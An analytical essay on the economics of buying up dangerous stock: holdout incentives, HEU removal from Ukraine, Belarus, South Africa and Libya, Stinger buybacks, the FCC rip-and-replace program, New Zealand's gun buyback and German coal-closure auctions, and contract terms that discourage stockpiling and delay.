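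A removal program reverses this, with a single buyer and many sellers. Suppose removing the HEU at each of 100 institutes is worth $5 million to a government. Sixty institutes have a reservation price of $1 million and forty have a reservation price of $3 million, but the government can't tell which are which. A final offer of $1 million would attract the sixty and leave the government $240 million better off, compared with $200 million if it offered everybody $3 million.

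The government would therefore like to offer $1 million and stop. But once the sixty have sold, it could gain another $80 million by offering $3 million to the rest, and the sixty know it will be tempted to do so. An institute that waits a year keeps its uranium in the meantime, which is worth about $90,000 to it, and then collects $3 million, worth $2.73 million today. It will therefore refuse anything below $2.82 million now. If the government could raise its offer after a month, the institute would hold out for about $2.98 million, so a buyer who cannot commit to its first offer pays even the willing sellers almost as much as the most reluctant holders demand.

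Real removal programs are slower than this. A program with a few teams and a few shipping containers can't clear 100 sites the month after it raises its price, so a holder who waits may go to the back of a long queue. Economists have shown that Coase's result fails if a monopolist has to pay even a little for the capacity to sell, and limited shipping capacity should protect a buyer in a similar way. Negotiators also deal with holders one at a time, so they can pay one more than another as long as the others don't find out or don't feel entitled to the same.

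Liski and Montero (2009), in *On Coase and Hotelling*, show another way the comparison with Coase fails. They study a single buyer of a resource such as oil, who will switch to a costlier substitute when the oil runs out. On Coase's reasoning, sellers should gain by waiting only if their costs differ, because if costs are the same there is no reluctant seller to wait for. Liski and Montero find that identical sellers gain too. The buyer will pay the full price of the substitute as soon as the last barrel is gone, so nobody will sell that barrel for less.

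Suppose oil costs $10 a barrel to extract and the substitute costs $80. The last barrel sells for $80. With interest at 5%, an owner who sells ten years earlier needs about $53 to do as well, which is the $10 extraction cost plus the discounted value of the $70 margin. The buyer can lower this price only by making the oil last longer, which delays the switch to the substitute. If it could promise to put off buying the last bit of oil until the very distant future, sellers would compete to sell first and the price would fall to $10. But the buyer would want to break that promise as soon as the rest of the oil was gone.

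The model doesn't fit uranium removal exactly, because a government that removes uranium doesn't consume it. But it still suggests that holders will consider what the buyer would spend if they refused. If the alternative to removal is spending $15 million on guards and fences, a holder who would accept $1 million may still ask for close to $15 million.

### Owners who wait and buyers who do not pay

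The buyer may have as good a reason as the seller to delay a deal, according to Harstad's *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (a 2013 working paper, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2016). Harstad's main example is a tropical forest. The owner could make money by cutting it down, and a foreign government would pay more than that to keep it standing. But the government benefits for as long as the owner leaves the trees alone, whether or not it has paid.

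Suppose the owner of a forest would earn $4 million from cutting it, the government would lose $20 million if she did, and the sale price is $10 million. Each year the government decides whether to buy, and if it doesn't, the owner decides whether to cut. If she were sure that the government would buy next year, she would leave the forest alone, since $10 million in a year is better than $4 million now. But then the government could safely put off the purchase year after year, so her expectation would be wrong. If she were sure that the government would never buy, she would cut at once, so the government ought to buy immediately to prevent it, which would make that expectation wrong too.

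Harstad's model has only one stable outcome, in which both sides act unpredictably. If money next year is worth 90% of money now, the government has about a 7% chance of buying the forest each year, and the owner has about a 9% chance of cutting it. By Harstad's formulas, the forest has a 47% chance of eventually being bought and a 53% chance of being cut, although both sides would have gained from a sale on the first day.

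In this model, the owner gains by making the forest more profitable to cut, for example by building a logging road, because the greater threat makes a purchase more likely. If cutting would earn $5 million instead of $4 million, the chance of a purchase rises from 7% to 11% a year. She gains nothing by making the forest more valuable to the buyer, because a higher price makes the buyer slower to pay.

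Harstad gives two examples of sellers who carried out the threat. In a Roman legend, a woman offered King Tarquin nine books of prophecy at a steep price. When he declined, she burned three and asked the same price for the other six. He laughed, so she burned three more, and he paid the original price for the last three. More recently, villagers in the Solomon Islands agreed to protect dolphins in return for 2.4 million Solomon Islands dollars from the Earth Island Institute, received little of it, and killed as many as 900 dolphins in retaliation.

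The result depends on the buyer being free to refuse to negotiate. Harstad notes that if the owner could force the government to negotiate, they would agree immediately. It also depends on the buyer being content as long as the owner does no harm, which is less true of uranium than of trees. Stored HEU carries some risk of theft every year, so a buyer that takes the risk seriously loses by waiting. But officials who believe a site is fairly secure can put off a purchase, much as Harstad's buyer does. Potter and Nurick report in *The Hard Cases* that Ukraine asked the United States about removing its HEU right after the Kazakh purchase of 1994. Washington was worn out by its internal fights over that operation and did not respond positively. A decade later, when Washington wanted the uranium, Ukraine had decided to keep it.

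### Kharkiv

In Soviet times, the Kharkiv institute used its highly enriched uranium for experiments on satellite power supplies. By 2005 it had little money for such work, and most of the people qualified to do it had retired. Some of its scientists still hoped to resume the work, but the uranium's usefulness for research can't have been the main obstacle to giving it up.

Ukrainian sources told Potter and Nurick's colleagues that the uranium also gave the institute a special administrative status, which made it harder for the government to cut off its electricity over unpaid bills. The uranium attracted foreign attention and money too, including American money for better security. The director, Ivan Nikludov, held a senior post in the National Academy of Sciences and could put his case to ministers in person. In 2004 three ministries, the security service and the academy jointly concluded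 that Ukraine should keep the uranium.

The American offer was also worth less than it looked. The $4 million was for a critical assembly, a very low-power experimental reactor that would run on LEU. Ukrainian rules required such a facility to be several kilometres from the nearest inhabited area, which in effect ruled out building one at the institute. One member of staff called the project a "fantasy" and said it would do little good unless it was part of a larger plan for nuclear research. The United States was prepared to spend $53,000 a kilogram, but the institute may have valued the result at a small fraction of that.

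Some Ukrainians also doubted that the United States would keep its promises. In 1998 it had persuaded Ukraine to withdraw from work on Iran's Bushehr reactor, which was expected to bring contracts and jobs to Kharkiv. In return, the United States promised the region aid and investment, but many residents believed that what arrived fell far short of what they had lost. Scientists, officials and members of parliament all brought up this promise when Potter and Nurick's colleagues interviewed them. A foreign ministry official had a similar complaint about a project to destroy missile fuel at Pavlograd, saying that the United States had lost interest once it had what it wanted.

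A holder may refuse an offer it would otherwise accept if the buyer has broken earlier promises. If the holder thinks a promised $4 million has only a 40% chance of arriving, the promise is worth $1.6 million to it, and the buyer would have to promise $10 million for the offer to be worth $4 million. A buyer that saves money by neglecting one deal may therefore have to spend several times those savings on the next.

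Several Ukrainians suggested that the institute would give up the uranium for a larger package that included a program of work as well as equipment. They mentioned fusion research, supplies of nuclear fuel and relief from gas debts, and some wanted other countries such as Sweden to join in so that Ukraine would not have to rely on American promises. This points to bargaining, though Potter and Nurick could not tell how much the director still believed in the scientific value of the stock.

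Ukraine got a larger package in 2010. At a summit in Washington that April, President Viktor Yanukovych promised to remove all of the country's HEU within two years. The United States promised replacement fuel and a neutron source for the Kharkiv institute, which would be a much more ambitious research machine than the critical assembly. American help was estimated at about $60 million, roughly 15 times the earlier offer. The last of the HEU left Ukraine in March 2012, bringing the total removed from Kharkiv and two other sites to 234 kilograms.

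The institute therefore seems to have gained by waiting. Discounted at 10% a year for five years, the new package would have been worth $37 million in 2005, more than nine times the offer the institute turned down. But the political circumstances had also changed. Yanukovych had just taken office and wanted good relations with Washington, and President Obama had taken up the matter himself, as Potter and Nurick had urged an American president to do. The neutron source took years longer than planned, and Russian shelling damaged it in 2022. Holders elsewhere could conclude from Kharkiv that they should hold out for more, or that they should insist on delivery before giving up their material.

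### Sosny

Belarus kept its HEU at a research centre at Sosny, near Minsk. The stock contained at least 170 kilograms of U-235, and about 40 kilograms of the material was weapons-grade. The main research reactor had not run since the late 1980s, but in 2005 the centre started a new experimental assembly that used uranium enriched to 90%. Continued use was therefore a more believable reason for refusing than it was at Kharkiv. President Alexander Lukashenko reportedly called the uranium a national treasure that Belarus would never give up. According to Potter and Nurick, he also thought Belarus had been foolish to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, for which it had received little compensation.

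At Sosny, the buyer was almost as reluctant as the holder. The Bush administration did not want to appear to reward a government it called Europe's last dictatorship, and a 2006 law banned most American aid to the Belarusian state. Political damage from paying makes a deal less valuable to the buyer, just as transport costs do. If removal is worth $40 million to a buyer, but officials would give up as much as $35 million to avoid being seen handing money to Lukashenko, the most they will pay is $5 million.

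Officials got round this for a while by keeping the talks technical. In late 2007 the Belarusian academy of sciences reportedly agreed to send Russia 44 kilograms of fresh fuel from an abandoned mobile reactor. Russia would dilute it and return it as low-enriched uranium for a new research assembly, while the United States paid the costs and arranged a research project for the centre's scientists. Another 41 kilograms, of used fuel, was to follow under a separate agreement. By late 2010 about 85 kilograms had left Belarus, which matches the combined total.

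In December 2010, Belarus and the United States announced that Belarus would give up the rest of its highly enriched uranium by 2012. The United States would help remove it and look favourably on inviting Belarus to the next nuclear security summit, which was recognition that President Lukashenko seldom got from the West. Later that month, his police broke up protests over his re-election and jailed several of his opponents. The United States imposed new sanctions, and in August 2011 Belarus suspended the uranium deal in response.

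The Stanley Foundation's *Russia's Nuclear Security Policy* (2015) found that by March 2015 Belarus was the only country in the Russian return program that still had fresh HEU fuel to send back. The Nuclear Threat Initiative still counted it among the countries with weapons-usable material in 2023. The sequence of events suggests that Belarus had mainly wanted recognition, which the United States no longer offered after the sanctions, though it may have hoped for better terms. Belarus lost little by suspending the deal, since it kept the uranium, which gave the United States a reason to approach it again.

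### South Africa and Libya

South Africa made its own HEU for the six nuclear weapons it built and then dismantled around 1990. It still had about 220 kilograms in 2015, according to an investigation by the Center for Public Integrity, a group of American journalists. President Obama wrote to President Jacob Zuma in 2011 urging him to have the uranium diluted, and Zuma refused. At the 2012 summit, Zuma defended his country's right to process its own minerals, including uranium.

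At $22,000 a kilogram the stock was worth less than $5 million, but South Africa had long used HEU to make medical isotopes, which earned far more. Waldo Stumpf, a former head of South Africa's atomic energy corporation, asked the journalists why the country should give away such valuable material. His explanation was reasonable at first, but it became weaker as South Africa converted its research reactor to LEU and then began making isotopes with LEU too, yet still kept the HEU.

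Principle and status probably matter more. South African officials have often objected that the countries asking others to give up HEU keep huge amounts themselves. In 2011 South Africa did return about six kilograms of used fuel that the United States had supplied, so it did not oppose all removal, but it refused to give up uranium it had made itself. There is little sign that it was waiting for a better price, and it would probably have refused a somewhat larger offer too.

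Libya's delay was much more clearly a bargaining tactic. Libya had given up its weapons program in 2003 and had already sent away its fresh HEU. In November 2009 it was due to send Russia the last 5.2 kilograms, which were in used reactor fuel. Technicians had loaded the fuel into seven transport casks when the government refused to let the Russian plane take them. According to American diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks later published, Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, the leader's son, told the American ambassador that Libya was fed up with how little it had received for disarming. He complained about arms sales, nuclear cooperation and a lack of respect for his father.

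The uranium was worth about $100,000 at most. Libya's bargaining power came from the danger of leaving it there, since the casks were not designed for long storage and visiting Americans saw only one guard. Harstad's model predicts this kind of behaviour when a buyer starts to ignore the holder. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton sent a message affirming that the United States valued its relationship with Libya, and the fuel left on 21 December, after a month's delay that apparently gained Libya little beyond her attention.

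These four cases only partly support the objection that payment leads holders to wait. Kharkiv and Libya wanted more than they had been given, but both also believed that the United States had failed to honour an earlier bargain. South Africa cared about the principle, and Belarus wanted recognition. There is little evidence that anyone refused simply because another country had been paid more.

### Doing the easy cases first

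American officials knew that Kharkiv and Sosny would be difficult, so they started with other sites, which they called "low-hanging fruit". They hoped early successes would build trust and momentum. Starting there also made practical sense, because removing uranium from Latvia ended the risk there even if Belarus refused to give up its own. By May 2008 the program had sent about 604 kilograms of HEU from ten countries back to Russia.

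Shipments from Uzbekistan, the Czech Republic and Latvia between September 2004 and May 2005 came to about 12 kilograms, while Kharkiv and Sosny together held at least 20 times as much. The National Academy of Sciences' *Minimizing Civil Highly Enriched Uranium Stocks by 2015* (2009) warned that officials were concentrating on sites they could finish quickly and that talks with many others had stalled. Potter and Nurick add that, because of the focus on easy sites, nobody was thinking hard about what the difficult ones would need. They suspect that the United States missed a chance at Kharkiv after Ukraine's change of government in early 2005.

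The order of the deals also affects what the remaining holders expect. The early deals were fairly uniform, with the United States usually providing LEU fuel or its cash value. This helped the buyer, because a country that sees ten others accept a standard package has less reason to expect a special one. But research reactor operators are a small community, and they also hear how the buyer treated earlier holders after the uranium had gone. Serbia gave up its fresh HEU in 2002 on the promise of help with its used fuel, and the last of that fuel left in 2010. Keeping such promises makes the next holder cheaper to persuade.

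In principle, the last holder should have had little extra bargaining power, since the uranium at each site was dangerous by itself and removing most of it was worth nearly as much as removing all of it. Politicians gave the last holders more power by setting deadlines for removing everything. In 2009 Obama promised to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years, and he held a series of summits at which leaders announced what they had given up. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 29 countries and Taiwan had no highly enriched uranium left by the end of the last summit in 2016. The summits gave leaders such as Yanukovych publicity and a reason to act, but the last few holders can also see from a deadline for complete removal how badly the buyer needs their agreement.

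Starting with the easy cases was probably right, because they were cheap and the uranium was dangerous, but leaving the hard ones until afterwards was a mistake. Potter and Nurick advised hiring more people to do both at once, which would have cost very little compared with the $60 million that Ukraine eventually got.

### Stinger missiles

In the nuclear cases each holder was a government or a large institute, but the United States has also tried to buy dangerous stock from many private holders. Between 1986 and 1989 the Central Intelligence Agency gave Afghan fighters about 2,300 Stingers, which are shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, to use against the Soviet army. When the Soviets left, the agency wanted the unused missiles back before anyone fired them at an airliner.

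The CIA began buying back Stinger missiles from Afghanistan with about $10 million. In July 1993 *The New York Times* reported that the agency was seeking another $55 million because it had to outbid other buyers. In *Ghost Wars* (2004), the journalist Steve Coll puts the price in the mid-1990s at $80,000 to $150,000 a missile, or two to four times what a new one had cost the American army. At $100,000 each, the combined $65 million would have bought 650 missiles.

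A commander who read about the larger budget had good reason to wait. If he turned down $80,000 and got $150,000 three years later, he would have earned 23% a year, provided he was still alive and the missile still worked. But many commanders sold. Coll attributes this to the small part aircraft played in the civil war they were then fighting, which meant the missiles were of little use to them. In 1996 the agency was still missing about 600 missiles.

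The Taliban had collected 53 Stinger missiles, worth between $4 million and $8 million at the going rate. This was a great deal of money for a poor movement at war, but they told the CIA that they would keep the missiles because they might have to fight Iran. Other holders, who had different plans for their missiles, sold at the same price.

### Television stations in the spectrum auction

The best numerical evidence of holders refusing to sell for strategic reasons comes from television broadcasting rights, which aren't dangerous. In 2016 and 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission bought these rights from stations so that it could sell the frequencies to mobile phone companies. It offered high prices at first and lowered them each round. A station could drop out at any time and keep broadcasting, but the commission then had to find it a channel in the smaller band left for television.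 Once an area had no room for another station, the commission stopped lowering its offer to that station and had to pay that amount.

This gave an owner of several stations a reason to hold one back. Suppose a company has two stations in the same city, each worth $20 million as a business. If it offers both, the price falls to $30 million and the company gains $10 million on each, or $20 million in total. If it keeps one on the air, that station takes up a channel, so the commission runs out of room sooner and the price of the other stops falling at $60 million. The company then gains $40 million from selling one station, twice as much as from selling both.

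*Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (Doraszelski, Seim, Sinkinson and Wang, 2017) estimated what each station was worth and simulated the auction with and without owners strategically withholding stations. Withholding raised the total paid to stations by between 13.5% and 42.4%. The commission paid about $10 billion, so on these estimates between $1.2 billion and $3 billion of that would have been due to withholding. The simulation shows what owners stood to gain, but does not prove that they all did it. Investors had noticed the opportunity, however, and private equity firms bought dozens of stations in the years before the auction. They could not create new licences, so the total stock did not grow, but their purchases gave more of it to owners who could profit by withholding some.

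The auction also shows how expensive the last units can be. The commission first tried to clear 126 megahertz of spectrum, but the stations wanted $86 billion for it and the phone companies would pay only about $23 billion. The commission reduced its target three times and cleared 84 megahertz for $10 billion. Clearing 50 percent more spectrum would have cost more than eight times as much. Part of that difference came from real scarcity in crowded cities, where many stations did not want to sell. The commission avoided the higher price only because its rules allowed it to buy less spectrum. A government that has promised to remove every kilogram of HEU cannot reduce its target in the same way.

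## Terms that discourage stockpiling and delay

A buyer that can't reduce its target can still choose the terms of its offer. Most of the terms below remove a reason to acquire more stock or to wait for a better price.

### Deciding which stock qualifies

If a government announces in June that it will pay only for stock that holders already had in January, nobody can profit by buying more in June. A cut-off date in the past thus makes premise 4 of the accumulation objection (that holders can still acquire units that will qualify) false. A future date encourages stockpiling, because holders know how long they have to buy more.

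If the government pays only for stock bought before a cutoff date, it must be able to tell when the stock was bought, which takes invoices, import records or serial numbers that are hard to forge. The date must also come before the first rumours of the program, or people who heard them will already have bought stock that qualifies. Anyone who bought after the date has dangerous stock that the government won't pay for, and so has little reason to report it.

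If the buyer caps the quantity it will pay for, holding more than the cap doesn't raise the payment. Quotas on carbon credits for waste gas set such a cap, and waste at three Russian plants rose sharply once their limits no longer applied. The buyer has to base the cap on figures from before holders knew about the program. Even then, a holder with more than the cap has no reason to give up the rest.

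A price cap works against premise 3, that the payment covers the cost of a further unit. Suppose a new machine costs $500 and owners of old ones would sell them for $200. At a price of $300, they will sell the old machines, but nobody will buy a new one to resell at a loss. The gap between the cost of a new unit and the price an owner would accept is narrower for goods that don't wear out. At the contract prices of the Russian purchase, a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium cost about $22,000 to make and was worth about $13,000 as fuel, so only a price between those figures would have attracted a seller without paying for new production. A holder with a better use for the uranium than fuel would have refused such a price.

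A ban on new acquisition also removes premise 4, and it stops sellers from spending the payment on more of the same stock. The government needs control over the buyers or their suppliers, and it needs to act quickly, because people rush to buy when they see a ban coming. A ban can also make existing stock more expensive to buy. The United States stopped registering new machine guns for private owners in 1986, and those already registered now sell for tens of thousands of dollars. A ban on possession avoids this, because an owner who must give up the gun can't lawfully sell it to another private owner.

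### Huawei and ZTE equipment in American networks

Many small American phone and internet companies built their networks with cheap equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The US government came to see this equipment as a security threat, and in March 2020 a law required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to reimburse smaller carriers for removing, destroying and replacing it. Carriers with up to ten million customers can apply, according to the program rules reproduced by CustomsMobile.

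The law at first covered equipment that carriers had obtained before 14 August 2018. In December 2020, when Congress first provided money, it moved the cut-off date to 30 June 2020, the day the FCC designated the two companies as threats. Both dates were in the past when Congress chose them, so no carrier could buy equipment in order to claim for it. But the change rewarded carriers that had kept buying for almost two years after the original date, and they may take the next cut-off date less seriously. Congress had a good reason to make the change, since the newer equipment might otherwise have stayed in the networks.

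The law also forbids carriers that accept the money from buying more of the listed equipment, even with their own funds. Carriers are therefore unlikely to restock. Nobody seems to have bought extra equipment to claim money for it, though no one has studied this closely. Delays have been the program's main problem.

Congress provided $1.9 billion for the program, but the FCC approved $4.98 billion in costs, according to its *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Carriers with two million customers or fewer had priority, and in 2022 they could claim 39.5% of their approved costs. The law gave each carrier one year from its first payment to finish the job. Few companies will tear out a network they can't afford to rebuild. By January 2023 many carriers had begun some work, but they said lack of money was the main obstacle to finishing.

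In December 2024 Congress let the commission borrow the missing $3.08 billion. The following spring the commission raised the smaller carriers' reimbursement to 100% of their approved costs and gave most of them a new deadline of 8 May 2026. Carriers that had gone ahead with their own money could also claim the higher amount, so nobody got a better rate by waiting. But nobody had promised them this in 2022, when a promise might have persuaded more of them to start.

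Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) reports that carriers had certified 53 of the 126 projects in the smaller-carrier group as finished by mid-June 2026, up from 13 the previous December. So about three-quarters of the completions came in the six months around the deadline. Most of the other carriers got extensions, and the commission had recently granted more when Neenan reported on the program in September in *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List* (2026). Level 3, a larger company, got only about 30% of its approved costs and has until May 2027.

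The commission had approved only $1.49 billion in claims by the end of May 2026, less than Congress had provided in 2020. Money was still a problem, because carriers claim after they have done the work, and each carrier was short even while the program as a whole had plenty left. The government has since repaid the loan from a spectrum auction that raised $3.572 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction*.

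### Safe substitutes and payment on delivery

The carriers receive most of their payment as new equipment from other manufacturers. A safe substitute like this lets the holder keep doing what it did with the dangerous stock, so it will accept a lower price. It also leaves the holder little or no spare cash for restocking. Low-enriched uranium fuel served the same purpose in the research reactor programs.

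The substitute has to suit the holder, and the small reactor offered to Kharkiv did not. It also has to arrive. In the spring of 2026, 35% of the carriers that sent status reports to the FCC had trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17% six months earlier. Smaller shares had problems with labour, weather or permits.

Offering a substitute worth more than the original can also encourage stockpiling. If a carrier could exchange a $50,000 radio for one worth $100,000, it would have a reason to acquire more old radios before any cut-off date. The commission's reviewers therefore compare what the new equipment does with what the old equipment did, and check each claim against a catalogue of prices.

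Paying in stages, as each delivery is verified, limits what either side can lose if the other breaks its promise. Suppose an institute agrees to sell 100 kilograms of highly enriched uranium for $5 million. If either side fulfills its whole promise first, the other can keep both the uranium and the money. With ten deliveries of ten kilograms, each followed by a payment of $500,000, neither can lose more than a tenth of the deal. A holder that remembers broken promises, as the Ukrainians did, then has less reason to hold out for a higher price to cover the risk. The buyer also avoids paying for stock that never existed, like some of the gas in the Russian reports.

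Staged payment does not by itself discourage stockpiling, because a holder can deliver newly acquired stock in stages as easily as old stock. It also requires inspectors to have access to the sites. The FCC reviews invoices before it pays, inspects sites, and can demand all of its money back from a carrier that breaks the rules. In May 2026 it proposed a $14,000 penalty for a company that had refused to let inspectors into two buildings. Another carrier agreed to pay $11,000 after it could not confirm that it had destroyed its equipment properly, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. The commission considers fewer than one payment in a thousand improper, but that rate is better evidence about invoices than about where the old equipment went.

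### New Zealand's price list

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. Six days later the New Zealand government restricted many semi-automatic firearms by reclassifying them, and on 11 April Parliament banned them. Owners had from 20 June to 20 December to hand them in for payment. *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (Office of the Auditor-General, 2020) describes what followed in detail.

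New Zealand's police hired the accounting firm KPMG to set a base price for each make and model, using market values from just before the Christchurch attacks. Owners got 95% of the base price for a new or nearly new gun, 70% for a used one and 25% for one in poor condition.

Paying by condition or age makes premise 3 false for junk. A flat price of NZ$1,000 would have attracted broken rifles worth NZ$100, encouraged people to look for more of them, and offended owners of new rifles. In New Zealand, only 2% of the guns handed in were in poor condition. American buybacks usually pay flat prices, and in one survey about a quarter of sellers said their guns did not work properly. The two countries were buying different kinds of gun, so prices explain only part of the difference. Even New Zealand's top rate was less than a new gun had cost, and the restrictions came in so quickly that people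 had little time to buy new guns to hand in.

The system depended on assessors who could judge a gun's condition, since rating a gun nearly new instead of used added NZ$500 in this example. The police trained the assessors, told them not to value guns belonging to people they knew, and checked a sample of their decisions from photographs. KPMG had also noticed that some guns were worth more in parts than whole, so with a careless price list, owners would have made money by taking them apart. The police paid dealers only what their stock had cost them, which gave dealers a reason to present it as their personal property. A control meant to keep dealers out of the public collection events did not work at first, and about 20% of dealers handed in guns there as personal items.

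The price list grew from 314 gun models to 454 while the program was running. In 42 cases the police raised a payment after the owner had handed in the gun, because the listed price had gone up. This in effect promised early sellers any later, higher price, although the auditors did not ask whether anyone sold earlier because of it.

By February 2020 owners had handed in 61,332 guns or had them modified to comply with the law. The government expected to pay about NZ$120 million in compensation, and the police expected to spend up to NZ$35 million on administration, nearly double their first estimate. Together that is roughly NZ$2,500 a gun. There were 605 collection events, each typically needing 16 police staff and nine contractors.

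Turnout is harder to judge, because nobody knew how many of the guns existed. Police estimates ranged from about 55,000 to 240,000, so owners may have surrendered nearly all of them or only a quarter. The police did have records of military-style semi-automatics, which had required a special endorsement on the owner's licence. Of an estimated 15,037, they had collected 10,009 by February 2020 and were processing another 4,211, for a total of 95%.

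Unlicensed owners could hand in a gun without being prosecuted but got no money for it. About 9% of the guns came in this way. Owners already breaking the law might well have preferred to keep quiet. A small payment might have brought in more of their guns, but it would also have rewarded people for owning them illegally.

### Making delay expensive

An offer that falls over time is meant to stop holders from waiting for a better price. The institute director in the earlier example turned down $4 million in the hope of getting $6 million a year later. If the law sets next year's offer at $3.5 million instead, waiting is worth only $3.48 million today at 10% interest, including the $300,000 that the uranium brings in during the year, so the director sells. Like a final offer, a falling one won't persuade holders who have a real use for the stock. It also works only if the buyer can't easily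 change the schedule and the stock doesn't become more valuable while the offer falls.

If a buyer promises early sellers that they will also receive any higher price it pays later, they can sell without fear of missing out, and the buyer is less likely to raise the price. In the earlier example of 100 institutes, a government bought uranium from sixty of them at $1 million each and could then gain $80 million by offering the other forty $3 million each. If it has promised the sixty the same price, raising the offer costs another $120 million, which is more than the gain, so it will stick to $1 million. The sixty know this and have no reason to wait. But the other forty will keep their uranium, which is a serious drawback if it is dangerous. Sellers also need to know what others received, and a buyer can evade the promise by giving a later seller a laboratory instead of cash.

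Holders have less reason to keep their stock or wait for a later offer if surrender becomes compulsory after a deadline. This requires courts that will uphold the rule and officials who know where the stock is. It fails if holders hide their stock or expect an extension.

### Germany's coal auctions

Germany used a falling ceiling price and compulsion to close coal-fired power plants. Under a law of July 2020, the owners of hard coal plants, and later of small plants burning lignite, a softer brown coal, submitted sealed bids stating the price per megawatt of capacity at which they would stop burning coal. Winners received what they bid. The law set a ceiling for each round, and from round 5 onwards, if owners offered too little capacity, the regulator would order the oldest plants to stop burning coal, with no compensation for their owners.

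*Coal Phase-Out in Germany* (Scott, Ngo Thuy and colleagues, 2022) gives the ceilings and the first four results. The later results come from *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023), by the regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, and from Enerdata's *Germany awards contract for the closure of Onyx's Zolling coal plant*. The amount for round 5 is the six-round total in Frontier Economics' *How (Not) to Auction the Phase-Out of Coal* (2023) minus the amounts for the other five rounds.

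| Round | Ceiling (€ per MW) | MW wanted | MW bought | Winning bids (€ per MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2020) | 165,000 | 4,000 | about 4,800 | 6,047–150,000 |
| 2 (2021) | 155,000 | 1,500 | 1,514 | 0–59,000 |
| 3 (2021) | 155,000 | 2,480 | about 2,130 | 0–155,000 |
| 4 (2021) | 116,000 | 433 | about 530 | 75,000–116,000 |
| 5 (2022) | 107,000 | 1,222 | about 1,000 | up to 107,000 |
| 6 (2022) | 98,000 | 698 | 472 | 98,000 |
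| 7 (2023) | 89,000 | 542 | about 280 | 45,000–85,200 |

Competition kept the cost of the first round to about €317 million, while paying every winner the ceiling would have cost about €790 million. In round 2 the highest winning bid was only €59,000. Scott and colleagues infer that the owners saw round 2 as in effect a final offer, because the law would cancel any further round that was not needed to meet its targets.

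Three months later the government unexpectedly asked for almost 2,500 MW. Too few owners bid, and some got the ceiling price of €155,000. The average price was about €102,800, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021). So an owner who had sold in round 2 could have earned far more by waiting. The ceiling had not fallen since then, but even a lower one might not have discouraged waiting, because prices below it depended on how much competition owners expected.

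Rounds 5 to 7 fell short of their targets, even though the threat of closure without payment was now real. The rule singled out the oldest plants, so owners of newer ones could skip the auction with little immediate risk. Electricity prices also rose sharply in 2022, which made coal plants more profitable as the ceiling fell. Frontier Economics argues that the law should have linked the ceiling to power prices. That would have brought in more bids during the crisis, but it would also have given owners a reason to wait whenever they expected prices to rise.

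Each closure can also make the remaining plants more valuable, because less competition raises electricity prices. By January 2023 the government had let plants with 4,166 MW, or 40% of the capacity it had bought, return to the market temporarily, which was possible because they were still standing. New Zealand's police crushed each gun in three places at the collection event, so the guns could not be returned to use.

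The regulator used compulsory closures to make up for what the auctions failed to buy. After round 7 came up 262 MW short, it ordered a plant of nearly 780 MW to stop burning coal, because it was the oldest left on the list. The owner would have received about €66 million at the round's highest winning price. In all, the auctions bought about 10,700 MW from 41 plants, and the regulator ordered three more plants, totaling 1,400 MW, to stop without payment. Any further closures will also be unpaid. The auctions had cost about €700 million by early 2023, according to Hertie School's *Coal phase-out auctions have cost Germany only about 700 million euros* (2023).

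Some of that money may have kept plants open. An old plant costs €30,000 to €50,000 per MW a year to maintain, and the average payment in round 1 was €66,259, so winning could cover a year or two of maintenance for an owner who was losing money. Scott and colleagues suspect that a few owners kept plants open in the hope of being paid, but consider this too risky to have been common. It would still be moral hazard, and paying only for plants owned before a past cut-off date would not have stopped it, since the owners had held the plants for decades.

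The auctions also ranked bids by cost per tonne of carbon dioxide, based on each plant's recent yearly emissions. This favoured modern plants, which ran for more hours, over old ones that emitted more per unit of electricity. Hamburg's Moorburg plant, which opened only in 2015, won in the first round, while older plants kept running and probably ran more than before. A buyer who pays by condition, age or danger needs to choose the measure carefully, because it determines which stock stays in use.

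### When the terms conflict

A low price saves money and discourages accumulation, but it can lead owners to hide their stock. Suppose a gun is worth $2,000 to its owner, who would lose the gun and pay $10,000 in penalties if the police found it after the deadline. If the owner thinks there is a 5% chance of being caught, keeping the gun is worth $1,400 on average, so the owner will hide it if the government offers less. If the police have the gun on record and the chance is 60%, the owner should give it up even for nothing. A government with good records can therefore pay less, while one without them may have to pay almost full value even when surrender is compulsory. This fits New Zealand, where the police could account for nearly all of the recorded guns but did not know how many unrecorded ones remained.

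Cut-off dates require records of when holders acquired their stock, and those records are often poor. Many New Zealand gun dealers had trouble proving what their stock had cost, and the police were still processing 144 of 517 dealer claims in February 2020. Requiring strict proof stops people who bought recently from cheating, but it also turns away honest holders who have lost their receipts, and who then keep their stock. The buyer could accept weaker proof but pay a lower price, so that honest holders would get something and anyone who bought the stock last month would lose money by selling it.

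A government can force holders to give up dangerous stock only where it has jurisdiction. New Zealand could ban its citizens' guns, but the United States had no lawful way to order Kazakhstan or Ukraine to hand over uranium by a certain date. A buyer dealing with another state can let its offer expire, threaten sanctions or persuade the holder's suppliers to stop selling, but the holder can still keep the stock. Even at home, a government may have to pay first. Germany's constitution protects owners against expropriation, and the country's earlier decision to speed up the closure of nuclear plants led to settlements of more than €2.4 billion. Scott and colleagues argue that offering coal plant owners money in the early rounds made it easier to close the remaining plants later without compensation.

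Promising early sellers more money if the price later rises makes it more expensive for the buyer to raise its offer, which it may need to do in an emergency. If Germany had promised the winners of round 2 of its coal plant auctions the average price of any later round, round 3 would have cost it at least another €66 million. Offering safe substitutes can also reduce competition in an auction. Owners of German coal plants that supplied heat as well as electricity could claim a bonus for switching to another fuel instead of bidding, and many found the bonus more attractive. This closed coal plants without an auction but left fewer bidders in the auctions.

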